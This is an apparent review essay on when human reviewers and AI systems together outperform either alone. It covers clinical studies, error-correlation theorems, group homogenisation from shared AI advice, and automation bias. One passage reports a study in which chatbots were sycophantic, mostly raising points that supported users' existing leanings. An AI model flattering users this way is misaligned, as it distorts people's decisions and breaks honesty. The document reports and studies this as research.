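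The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the advice is right or wrong, and that correct advice never leads anyone to abandon a right answer. The example also keeps the person's habits fixed as the AI improves, though people may well trust a better adviser more. But matching the AI with 95% accuracy would take a large change in those habits. The person would have to accept correct advice in more than 90% of the cases they would otherwise get wrong, while still resisting wrong advice as well as before.

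### The condition in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The correction and spoiling rates can be calculated from the published counts.

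| Task | Clinicians first | AI alone | Final | c | s | c/s | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
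| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. These are necessarily the three studies with a high enough ratio of corrections to correct answers changed to wrong ones, because the condition is arithmetic. In all three, the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI to begin with.

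In the four failures, clinicians seem to have been hurt mainly by ignoring good advice. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but clinicians who had started with the right answer gave it up for wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time. The radiologists reading knee scans started with a wrong answer in 284 cases where the AI was right, and switched in only 46 of them. In the colorectal and X-ray studies, clinicians in the same position switched about 80% of the time. Warning staff against trusting the AI in response to the four failures could easily have made the results worse.

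The paper also proves a general result for yes-or-no decisions in which the final decision is the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree. The pair is more accurate than either member alone exactly when two conditions hold: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is more often wrong than right, and when it follows the AI against the person, the person is more often wrong than right. A further version drops the assumption about agreement, and one of its two inequalities is the review condition. These results hold however people reach their decisions. An organisation can check the conditions only once it has records of the person's answers, the AI's answers, the final decisions and the truth, so they are better for auditing a system than for predicting how a new one will perform.

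### Errors on the same cases

Reviewers can correct an AI error only if they know, or can work out, something the AI got wrong. They can do this more often when their own errors overlap less with the AI's.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 cases, only one is right on 32, and both are wrong on 4. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would get 96 right. If the person and the AI are wrong on the same 20 cases, the most they could get right together is still 80. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12 cases, and the most they could get right is 88.

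These ceilings assume that someone picks the right answer every time the person and the AI disagree. In the independent case, tossing a coin over the 32 disagreements gives 64 + 16 = 80 right answers on average, the same as each had alone, so any gain depends on choosing between them better than chance.

A more accurate AI makes it harder for a reviewer to decide when to overrule it. Suppose that, out of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI gets 95 right, the person gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 decisions, and the person will be wrong on 19 of those. The person could still correct the AI on the other four, but would need a good reason to overrule it in any particular case.

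### Where useful differences come from

Hemmer and colleagues ran one experiment on differences in information and another on differences in capability. In both, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

The first experiment, on house prices, tested the effect of giving people information the model lacked. The model estimated each price from the street, the city, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All 101 participants (after exclusions) saw these details for 15 houses, and about half of them, chosen at random, also saw a photograph. The model alone was off by an average of $163,080.

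| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the pair's small advantage over the model could have been chance. The advantage was clear when the photograph was included, even though the people alone were still much worse than the model.

Hemmer and colleagues then calculated how much the pair would have improved on the model by using the better of the two estimates for every house. This potential improvement was $42,995 per house without the photograph and $61,970 with it. Participants also achieved more of it with the photograph, 45% instead of 34%. But they made some other estimates worse, so the net improvement was $15,071. The photograph therefore gave people more to contribute and also seems to have helped them recognise when to contribute it.

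The second experiment tested capability, using blurred and distorted photographs of objects such as dogs and cars. Two groups totaling 144 people classified the same 15 images with advice from different models. Both models got 26.7% of these images wrong, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary model, partly on people's answers so that it would learn the images people found hard. In both groups, participants working alone got about 30% wrong. They got 24.7% wrong with the ordinary model's advice and 14.6% wrong with the complementary model's.

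The two advisers were equally accurate but produced very different results, because one made its mistakes where people didn't. This is good evidence that the overlap between human and AI errors matters independently of accuracy. The size of the gain is less informative, because the researchers chose the 15 images so that the models would have equal accuracy and different errors. On the full test set, the complementary model was less accurate, with 33.8% of its answers wrong against 26.7% for the other model. A hospital or bank can't choose its cases this way, so it would have to decide whether to accept a less accurate model whose errors overlap less with its staff's.

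### Why reliance has to vary from case to case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when a person and an algorithm together cannot do better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. They divide cases into types, such as clear scans and blurry ones, and give the person and the algorithm an average loss on each type. They assume that the pair's loss on a type depends only on those two losses and lies somewhere between them. The pair therefore never does better on any type than its better member, so the person and the algorithm cannot come up with something new together.

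Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if neither the person's loss nor the algorithm's loss varies across types of case. It is also impossible if one of the two is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person gives the algorithm's answer the same weight every time, for example by always splitting the difference.

In a hypothetical example, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.50. The patients are split evenly between two types.

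| | Doctor's loss (types 1, 2) | Algorithm's loss (types 1, 2) | Weight on doctor (types 1, 2) | Pair's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Better reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Better reliance, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first row, doctors trust themselves on the patients they judge badly, and the pair does worse than either member alone. In the second, doctors tend to trust themselves on the patients they judge well, but the pair still does worse than the algorithm alone. In the third, doctors are no better at choosing when to trust themselves, but they and the algorithm differ more across patient types, so the pair achieves complementarity and does better than either alone.

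The general condition combines both ingredients. If the algorithm has the lower average loss, the pair beats it when

(gap in average loss) × (average weight on the person) < covariance between the weight on the person and the person's relative advantage

The covariance is large when the person's advantage varies a lot and the weight follows it closely. In the second row, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.100, so the pair does worse than the algorithm by 0.025. In the third row, the right side is 0.175, so the pair does better by 0.05. The pair can do better even if both members find the same cases hard, as people and machines do with blurry images, as long as one of them has a big enough advantage on some cases.

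Donahue and colleagues also show that, in this model, a pair that beats both its members overall cannot beat the unaided person on every type of case. In the third row, the doctors' loss on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to groups of people, a system can become more accurate overall while serving one group worse than before.

The assumption that nothing new emerges is a strong one. In the spinal X-ray study, orthopaedists reached the right final answer in 10 of the 14 cases that both they and the AI had got wrong. Because the answers were yes or no, the orthopaedists had to reject a diagnosis that both had given, perhaps because a second look at the image helped. Fourteen cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but they show that a pair can occasionally exceed the limit set by its members' separate answers.

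### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that when a person and an AI disagree, following whichever is more confident can backfire, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each agent reports a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same agent, it does worse than the least accurate agent on some set of cases. This applies, for example, to following the more confident agent and to averaging the probabilities.

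The following 115 loan applicants, invented for illustration, show how it happens.

| Applicants | Of whom default | Officer's estimated risk | Model's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 15 | 10 | 67% | 10% |
| 85 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. Each gives 100 applicants a 10% risk of default, and 10 of them default. Each gives the other 15 applicants a 67% risk, and 10 of those default. If either decides alone and refuses the applicants it rates above 50%, it makes 15 errors. But every applicant that one rates at 67%, the other rates at 10%. Because 10% is further from 50% than 67% is, following the more confident estimate means approving everyone and making 20 errors. Averaging the two estimates has the same result.

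Refusing every applicant whom either the officer or the model rated as risky would have been a better rule, with only 10 errors. But the bank could not tell this from the estimates alone. When an officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, that figure is right on average, but two-thirds of the applicants in this group whom the model flags default. To discover this, the bank would need past cases with both estimates and the outcome, and it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

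The theorem has one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated agent when it is completely certain. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest having one side make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. A reviewer would intervene when the file plainly contradicts the output, for example when the model has read an income of $52,000 as $5,200. A strong feeling that the model is wrong isn't enough, because even 95% confidence can be misplaced once the model has disagreed.

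The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee that combining judgements will succeed. It doesn't show that combining them usually fails. Peng and colleagues say that success can be guaranteed with extra knowledge, either that the errors are independent or, learned from data, how the two sides' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Independence is hard to ensure, so an organisation that wants a guarantee is left with collecting the data.

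### Combining separate judgements by formula

With enough data, a formula can combine human and AI judgements instead of a person doing it. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did this for 4,800 distorted images, using nearly 29,000 classifications by 145 people and the outputs of five image-recognition models. Their statistical model estimates how reliable the people and the AI are and how correlated their judgements are, then calculates the most probable answer.

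Their benchmark for complementarity differs from the one used in the rest of this discussion. A person and a machine together must beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This tests whether a second opinion should come from the other kind of judge rather than from another of the same kind.

Write H and M for the strength of the person's and the machine's evidence, that is, how far the correct answer stands out from the noise. If r is the correlation between their judgements, and the noise is normally distributed and equally large for both, the strength of the combination is the square root of

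(H² + M² − 2rHM) / (1 − r²)

The combined evidence of two people has strength √(2H² / (1 + q)), where H is the strength of each person's evidence and q is the correlation between their judgements. The same formula applies to two machines. A mixed pair is best only if its combined evidence is stronger than that of two people or two machines. This limits how unequal the person and the machine can be, and beyond that limit a second judge of the stronger kind is the better choice. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the limit with correlations of 0.33 between person and machine, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between machines. The mixed pair is then best only if the machine's evidence is less than about 1.4 times as strong as the person's, or the person's less than about 1.3 times as strong as the machine's. If person and machine were uncorrelated, these limits would widen to about 2.4 and 2.1.

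The same formula shows that an ideal combination of judgments beats the better single judge whenever the weaker judge adds any information. But the formula requires every judge's reliability and every correlation between judges, and a loan officer glancing at a score knows none of these.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler formula, a regression that learns from past cases how much weight to give each judge's answer and confidence. The researchers applied it to a test in which neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to pick the real abstract of a study over one with altered results. The models were more accurate than the scientists, yet adding a scientist's judgement improved every combination of models. When the researchers left out confidence, the improvement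 was no longer reliable. Today's models are far stronger than Llama 2, and the researchers had deliberately avoided the best models available at the time because a vastly superior model might leave people nothing to add.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Organisations often start using a model before they have records of how it performs on their own cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, look for a rule that a rational person in that position can follow without ever doing worse than if they ignored the AI, and that sometimes does better. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. This is the easier of the two tests of success because it compares the result only with what the person would achieve alone.

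If the AI's forecasts carry at least some information and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, such a rule exists. The person starts from their own forecast and moves cautiously in the direction in which the AI's forecast departs from what they would have expected it to be. If the errors may be positively correlated, the rule exists only when

shared error < (AI's guaranteed link to the truth) × (share of the person's forecast that is noise)

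The first two terms are covariances, taken at the worst values the person considers possible. If a quarter of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the shared error must be less than a quarter of the AI's guaranteed link to the truth. Experts whose forecasts contain little noise can therefore rarely justify using an AI that tends to make the same mistakes they do. The exact condition assumes that errors are normally distributed and that forecasts are scored by squared error, though Byun and Wilder extend the result for negatively correlated errors to more general distributions.

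They then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced. It was 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view reduced these correlations to −0.34 and 0.50. No other prompt they tried made either correlation negative.

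The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how much people and models share blind spots. When an event is hard to predict, everyone who gives a middling probability misses by a similar amount in the same direction, whatever their reasoning. The human forecasts in this data are also a poor guide to what skilled forecasters could add. Their mean squared error was 0.51, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score.

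A second set of bounds, from *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), deserves less weight. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that once the correlation between two agents' errors passes a threshold, no rule based on their answers and stated confidence can beat the better agent. They assume normally distributed evidence and exclude discussion that produces new answers. Their formula for the threshold holds only when both agents are barely better than chance. For two agents with 80% accuracy, it gives 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation, yet the paper uses the same accuracy to illustrate a threshold of 0.8. Shared errors do limit the gain from combining answers, but an organisation shouldn't use this formula to decide whether a reviewer is worth having.

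## How AI advice makes people's answers alike

Advice that makes each person more accurate can still make a group less accurate. A hospital may have three radiologists read the same scan, and a bank may have a committee vote on a large loan. Both count on one person to notice what another misses. If everyone has seen the same AI recommendation, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

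Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study how AI advice affects unique human knowledge, meaning what people know that the AI does not. They found that people who receive the same AI's advice each become more accurate, but their answers become more similar and contain less that the AI didn't already know. The title refers to the cyborgs of *Star Trek*, who perform strongly but have no individuality.

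### More accuracy, less unique knowledge

With the earlier symbols for the AI's accuracy (p), the person's accuracy (h) and the share of the person's right answers that wrong advice loses (m), the share of cases that show unique human knowledge is

without advice: (1 − p)h

with advice: (1 − p)h(1 − m)

Unique human knowledge counts only cases where the AI is wrong, so correct advice can't raise it. Wrong advice can only reduce it or leave it unchanged, unless the advice somehow leads people to the right answer. A loss in an experiment is therefore unsurprising, and the useful findings are how big the loss is and whether it does any harm.

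In the earlier example, where advice raises a person's accuracy from 72% to 80%, correct advice fixes about 13 errors per 100 cases and wrong advice turns about 5 right answers into errors. The cases that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong therefore fall from about 17 to 12. For someone who decides alone, the trade is worthwhile because it yields a net gain of about 8 right answers.

In an earlier working paper, *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Fügener et al. (2019) discuss where this knowledge comes from. They argue that people often can't explain the rules they decide by, which makes those rules hard for an algorithm to copy. Image models weaken this argument, because they learn from labelled examples and don't need anyone to state a rule. Fügener et al. also point out that people differ in experience and education. This matters more for groups, because one member may know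 what another doesn't.

### The experiment with 100 images

On 8 August 2019, the researchers recruited 458 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone classified the same 100 photographs in random order. For each photograph, they chose among ten classes, such as a particular breed of dog. The screen showed the name of each class and 13 example pictures. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition model that classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

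The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group (146 people) received no advice. The second (160 people) saw the AI's top-ranked class. The third (152 people) also saw the AI's certainty rating, on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain". The experiment therefore compares different people with and without advice, rather than the same people before and after advice.

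Participants earned $1 for taking part and five cents for each correct answer, plus small bonuses for estimating their own score and, in the advised groups, for answering a survey. The average session took 57 minutes and paid $5.77. The payments rewarded people for their own accuracy and gave them no reason to care whether their answers matched someone else's. Participants learned their results only at the end, so they couldn't find out during the task which kinds of image the AI got wrong.

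The 2025 paper by Fügener and colleagues reuses this data, and its appendix reports how accurate individuals were. Replacing a person with the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, and giving the person the AI's advice raised it by 11.7 points. Since the AI was right on 77 images, people must have averaged about 68% alone and 80% with advice, so the experiment achieved complementarity for individuals.

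### From one person to ten

Fügener and colleagues (2021) then simulated groups by drawing participants at random, so group members never met or discussed an image. They found groups with AI advice "far less effective" than groups without it.

The 2025 appendix makes it possible to see where the difference arises. For each group size from one to ten, it gives a straight line relating the group's accuracy on an image to the AI's certainty about that image, from 0 to 1. These lines are later fits to the 2019 data and not results of the 2021 simulation. For ten people they are

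without advice: accuracy = 0.75 + 0.15 × certainty

with advice: accuracy = 0.20 + 0.83 × certainty

When the AI's certainty is 0.5, ten people reach about 83% without advice and about 62% with it. The advised group does better above a certainty of about 0.81, where the lines cross. The table gives the same calculation for smaller groups. Its columns for all images use a certainty of 0.76, roughly the average implied by the individual results.

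| Group size | Certainty 0.5, no advice | Certainty 0.5, advice | All images, no advice | All images, advice | Advice helps above a certainty of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 61% | 68% | 80% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 76% | 83% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 76% | 62% | 82% | 83% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 83% | 62% | 86% | 83% | 0.81 |

Using ten people instead of one removes more than half of the errors when they have no advice, but when they have advice it raises accuracy by only about three points, and hardly at all on the uncertain images. One person with advice is about as accurate as four without it, so an organisation that can afford only one or two people per case should give them the advice. An organisation that uses ten people per case would do slightly better to withhold it.

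For groups of ten people, advice lowers performance by about 21 points on images where the AI's certainty is 0.5, but by only about three points across the whole set. "Far less effective" fairly describes the 21-point drop but seems too strong for the three-point drop, although the gap might widen in groups larger than ten.

### Why wrong advice costs a group more

A group's vote is more likely to be right when the people who are wrong give different wrong answers. Suppose that 40% of people recognise the dog in a difficult photograph and the other 60% split evenly among the nine wrong classes. Each wrong class then gets about 7% of the votes, so a large group will choose the right class even though most of its members are wrong.

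Now suppose the AI advises everyone and is wrong. If its advice is followed by a quarter of the people who knew the answer and half of the people who didn't, 30% still vote for the right class, but about 43% vote for the AI's, so the group gets the image wrong. If the AI is right and half of the people who didn't know the answer follow it, individual accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but the group would have been right without the advice.

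If the AI is right on 75% of such images, individuals' average accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. The large group's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 75%, because the group now in effect gives the AI's answer every time.

*Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) shows with a theoretical model that this pattern is general. As a crowd grows, the harm from incorrect advice increases relative to the benefit from correct advice.

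Averaging numerical forecasts runs into the same trouble. Suppose ten forecasters and an AI are equally accurate, each with a mean squared error of 1, and their errors are independent. A forecaster who moves halfway towards the AI's forecast cuts their own error to 0.5. The average of ten forecasts made without advice has an error of 1/10, or 0.1. The average of the ten advised forecasts has an error of

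(1/2)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 1/10 = 0.275

Each forecaster has halved their own error, but the group's error has nearly tripled. Adding forecasters would shrink only the second term, because the first comes from the AI's error, which they all share. According to *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), the bias from shared information in general does not shrink as the crowd grows. Real forecasters' errors are partly correlated even without AI, so AI advice would usually increase the group's error by less than in this example.

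### Why showing the AI's certainty changed little

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper by Taudien, Fügener and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that participants who saw the AI's certainty accepted its suggestions less often overall, even when the AI was right. They could instead have followed the AI when its certainty was high and trusted themselves when it was low. Consistent with this, the 2025 appendix reports that people gave less weight to wrong advice but also slightly less to correct advice, and that their average accuracy hardly changed.

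People who see that the AI's certainty is low can be more careful, but they still have to find the right answer themselves. The images the AI was less certain about also tended to be harder for people. In the 2025 fits, a person working without advice is right about 73% of the time when the AI's certainty is 0.95 and 60% of the time when it is 0.5.

People also have to compare the AI's certainty with their own, and seeing the AI's certainty changes their own. Taudien and colleagues found that participants were generally less certain of their answers when the AI showed lower certainty. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised experiment in which people's self-confidence likewise moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. A person who becomes less certain when the AI shows less certainty has no clear signal to overrule it. The comparison is hard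 even without this effect, because the 2021 team found in separate experiments on delegation that people were often unaware of what they knew.

Showing the AI's certainty did make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. On a four-point scale, advice alone raised confidence in wrong answers by 0.26 points and in right ones by only 0.11. That larger rise for wrong answers would also weaken a group that tried to give more weight to its more confident members. When the AI's certainty was shown with the advice, confidence in wrong answers fell to slightly below the level without advice, while confidence in right answers stayed slightly above it.

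Groups may have benefited more than individuals from seeing the AI's certainty. For ten advised people who saw it, the 2025 fit is 0.36 + 0.66 × certainty. At a certainty of 0.5, that gives 69%, compared with 62% when they saw only the suggestion. Over all images, it gives about 86%, the same as ten people without advice. The likely reason is that following advice less often, right or wrong, does little for an individual but helps a large group, because wrong advice hurts the group more than correct advice helps it. Taudien and colleagues report the 2021 article's conclusion that showing certainty only slightly reduced the loss of unique human knowledge, but even a slight reduction may help a group of ten.

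### Giving less advice, or giving it later

Fügener and colleagues proposed personalising AI advice so that people wouldn't all receive the same suggestions. This worked well for individuals and for groups of every size they tested. Walzner and colleagues adapted the method to crowd size, withholding more advice from larger crowds. When they tried it with people classifying images, the crowd's accuracy rose.

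The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much advice to withhold. In those fits, a person working alone benefits from advice when the AI's certainty is above 0.47, while a group of ten benefits only above 0.81. An organisation would need to know how reliable the AI is on each kind of case before it could set such a limit. Staff might also work out that a missing suggestion means the AI is unsure, but that wouldn't push them all towards the same answer.

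*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested selective advice on people who were estimating risks. The system was designed to give advice only when the algorithm's assessment was more accurate than the person's first estimate, which was about a third of the time. With selective advice, people's assessments kept features that the algorithm's lacked. Those features almost completely disappeared when people received advice on every case. The paper also suggests that people who see an algorithm's output often enough may absorb its biases. If so, withholding advice later would not restore the lost variety.

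Another option is to let people answer first and treat the AI as one more member of the group. In the forecasting example, averaging the ten original forecasts with the AI's gives an error of 1/11, or 0.09, which is lower than the ten people achieve with or without advice. Natali et al. (2026) report that groups still improve when an AI joins as an average-performing teammate, and that groups outperform individuals even when the individuals have AI support. This approach requires several people per case, and many organisations have only one.

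It may be possible to correct for the advice's influence after people have seen it. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, observes that an advised crowd's average can over-represent the AI's opinion. In the forecasting example, the AI's opinion makes up half of the average, although the AI is only one of eleven equally good sources. The paper proposes shifting the average of people's final forecasts towards or away from the average of their initial ones, which requires asking for forecasts both before and after showing the advice. In the example, moving the average 9/11 of the way back to the initial one would give the AI its proper weight of 1/11. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the advised crowd, the unadvised crowd and the AI alone.

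Giving people different AI advisers might also help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of work on large language models (LLMs), notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. It also describes an experiment in which deliberation made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of the same model. Those groups had no human members, so we can only guess whether varied advisers would keep people's answers varied.

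### Where the group effect applies

Inception v3 is an old model, and current models recognise objects much better. The 2025 appendix also fits lines to subgroups of the data where the AI was either worse than people or far better. Estimating each subgroup's average certainty from its individual results gives these approximate accuracies for groups of ten.

| AI compared with one person | Ten people, no advice | Ten people, advice |
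|---|---|---|
| 8 points worse | 96% | 84% |
| 9 points better (all images) | 86% | 83% |
| 26 points better | 77% | 86% |

When the AI is far more accurate than its users, even a group of ten does better with its advice, so the 2021 article's warning is most relevant where people are about as good as the AI or better. People no longer match AI at sorting ordinary photographs, but they may match or beat it in cases that depend on information it doesn't have.

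The participants were also online workers with no special training. Professionals may have more unique knowledge to lose. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, people often knew the right answer when the AI failed, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Professionals may also be more willing to stand by what they know than workers paid five cents an image. The 2019 experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

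The measured harm arises only when someone pools several judgements. If one loan officer decides each application, only the officer's accuracy matters for that application, and advice improved it in this experiment. But an organisation may pool judgements without realising it. When a second officer reviews the first one's refusals, the bank expects the second to catch some of the first one's mistakes, which is less likely if both have seen the same score. If several lenders rely on one agency's score, they may also all refuse an applicant whom the agency misjudges, even if they never consult each other.

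### Advice from language models

Many people may now be consulting the same general-purpose chatbot without anyone planning it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls this a new form of social influence in forecasting, because the source is authoritative, always available and consulted in private. Someone collecting the forecasts could mistake them for independent because the forecasters had never spoken to each other.

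Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot responds to what the user already thinks. Chatbots also tend to agree with users and flatter them (sycophancy), which might be expected to push people's answers apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each participant made ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, depending on a random draw. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o.

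The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap by less, but it still didn't widen it relative to having no chat.

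This is good evidence that advice from language models can make people's decisions more alike, at least when they start from opposite sides. It is weaker evidence of the harm that Fügener and colleagues describe. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, and their choices converged more when it mentioned a number close to the right one. A group loses nothing useful when its members agree because they have all learned the right answer. The experiment also measured the distance between the average choices of two camps, which can shrink while people within each camp keep making different mistakes. Tasks such as giving money to a stranger have no correct answer, so any harm from becoming more alike on them would have to be something other than lost accuracy.

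*AI-augmented predictions* tested whether frontier AI assistants reduce the variety of people's forecasts enough to make a crowd's combined forecast worse. In the experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model. Some had one of two frontier assistants, while the control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Those with a frontier assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The data did not consistently show that reduced variety made the combined forecast worse. Because everyone had access to a model, the comparison can't show whether having any model at all makes forecasts more alike. Six questions are also few for detecting such an effect, because a crowd's shared error on one question can dominate the result, and one question in this study was a pronounced outlier.

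The results may also differ because people used the advice differently. The workers in 2019 saw one suggested answer on every image and could accept or ignore it. The forecasters could choose whether to consult the model and what to ask it, so two people using the same model might have had different conversations. One of the two frontier assistants was deliberately "noisy", but with the outlier excluded it still improved accuracy by 29%, compared with 41% for the better one. People may therefore have benefited from working through the question with a more capable model as well as from its forecast. If so, a chatbot that supplies facts and arguments should do less damage to a group than one that gives everyone the same answer.

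## Why reviewers miss errors and overrule correct answers

Reviewers accept wrong outputs and overrule correct ones for several different reasons, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A loan officer makes an error of commission by following an incorrect score despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. Errors of commission are easier to study because researchers can plant wrong recommendations and see who follows them.

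*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
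|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the correction rate. The spoiling rate is 100% minus the middle column, or about 18% to 20%. Inexperienced radiologists were therefore about as likely to spoil a right suggestion as to correct a wrong one, so their review would help only if the AI were wrong at least about half the time. Very experienced radiologists had a correction rate 2.6 times their spoiling rate, so their review would help an AI with an accuracy of up to 72%.

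The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for the machine's wrong one. Such cases were fairly rare in the four unsuccessful clinical studies described earlier.

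The bias sometimes does little damage overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Under the trial's strict definition, 12 readings counted as harm because pathologists adopted a wrong answer.

### Paying less attention to a better AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people may follow a system because they think its judgement is better than their own. They may be right. Checking also takes effort, and it finds errors less often as the AI improves.

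Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a simple model. A recruiter can follow the AI without effort or put in effort to check the candidate, which always reveals the right answer. Suppose the recruiter values avoiding that effort a tenth as much as getting a right answer. The recruiter then checks only when the AI's signal leaves them less than 90% sure. They check every candidate and make no errors if the signal always leaves them 89% sure, but they check nobody and get 9% wrong if a better AI always leaves them 91% sure. The recruiter is rational in both cases, but an employer who cares more about errors would want more checking.

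To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each screen 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the true scores were known. Recruiters worked without AI, with an AI that was right 75% or 85% of the time, or with a tool that gave the correct answer. They knew how accurate their tool was and practised on 12 applications with feedback. Dell'Acqua analysed the other 32 applications and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The estimates below adjust for the recruiters' characteristics.

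| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one. The paper's best-known claim, that the better AI led to worse decisions, has much less support. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference is larger on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

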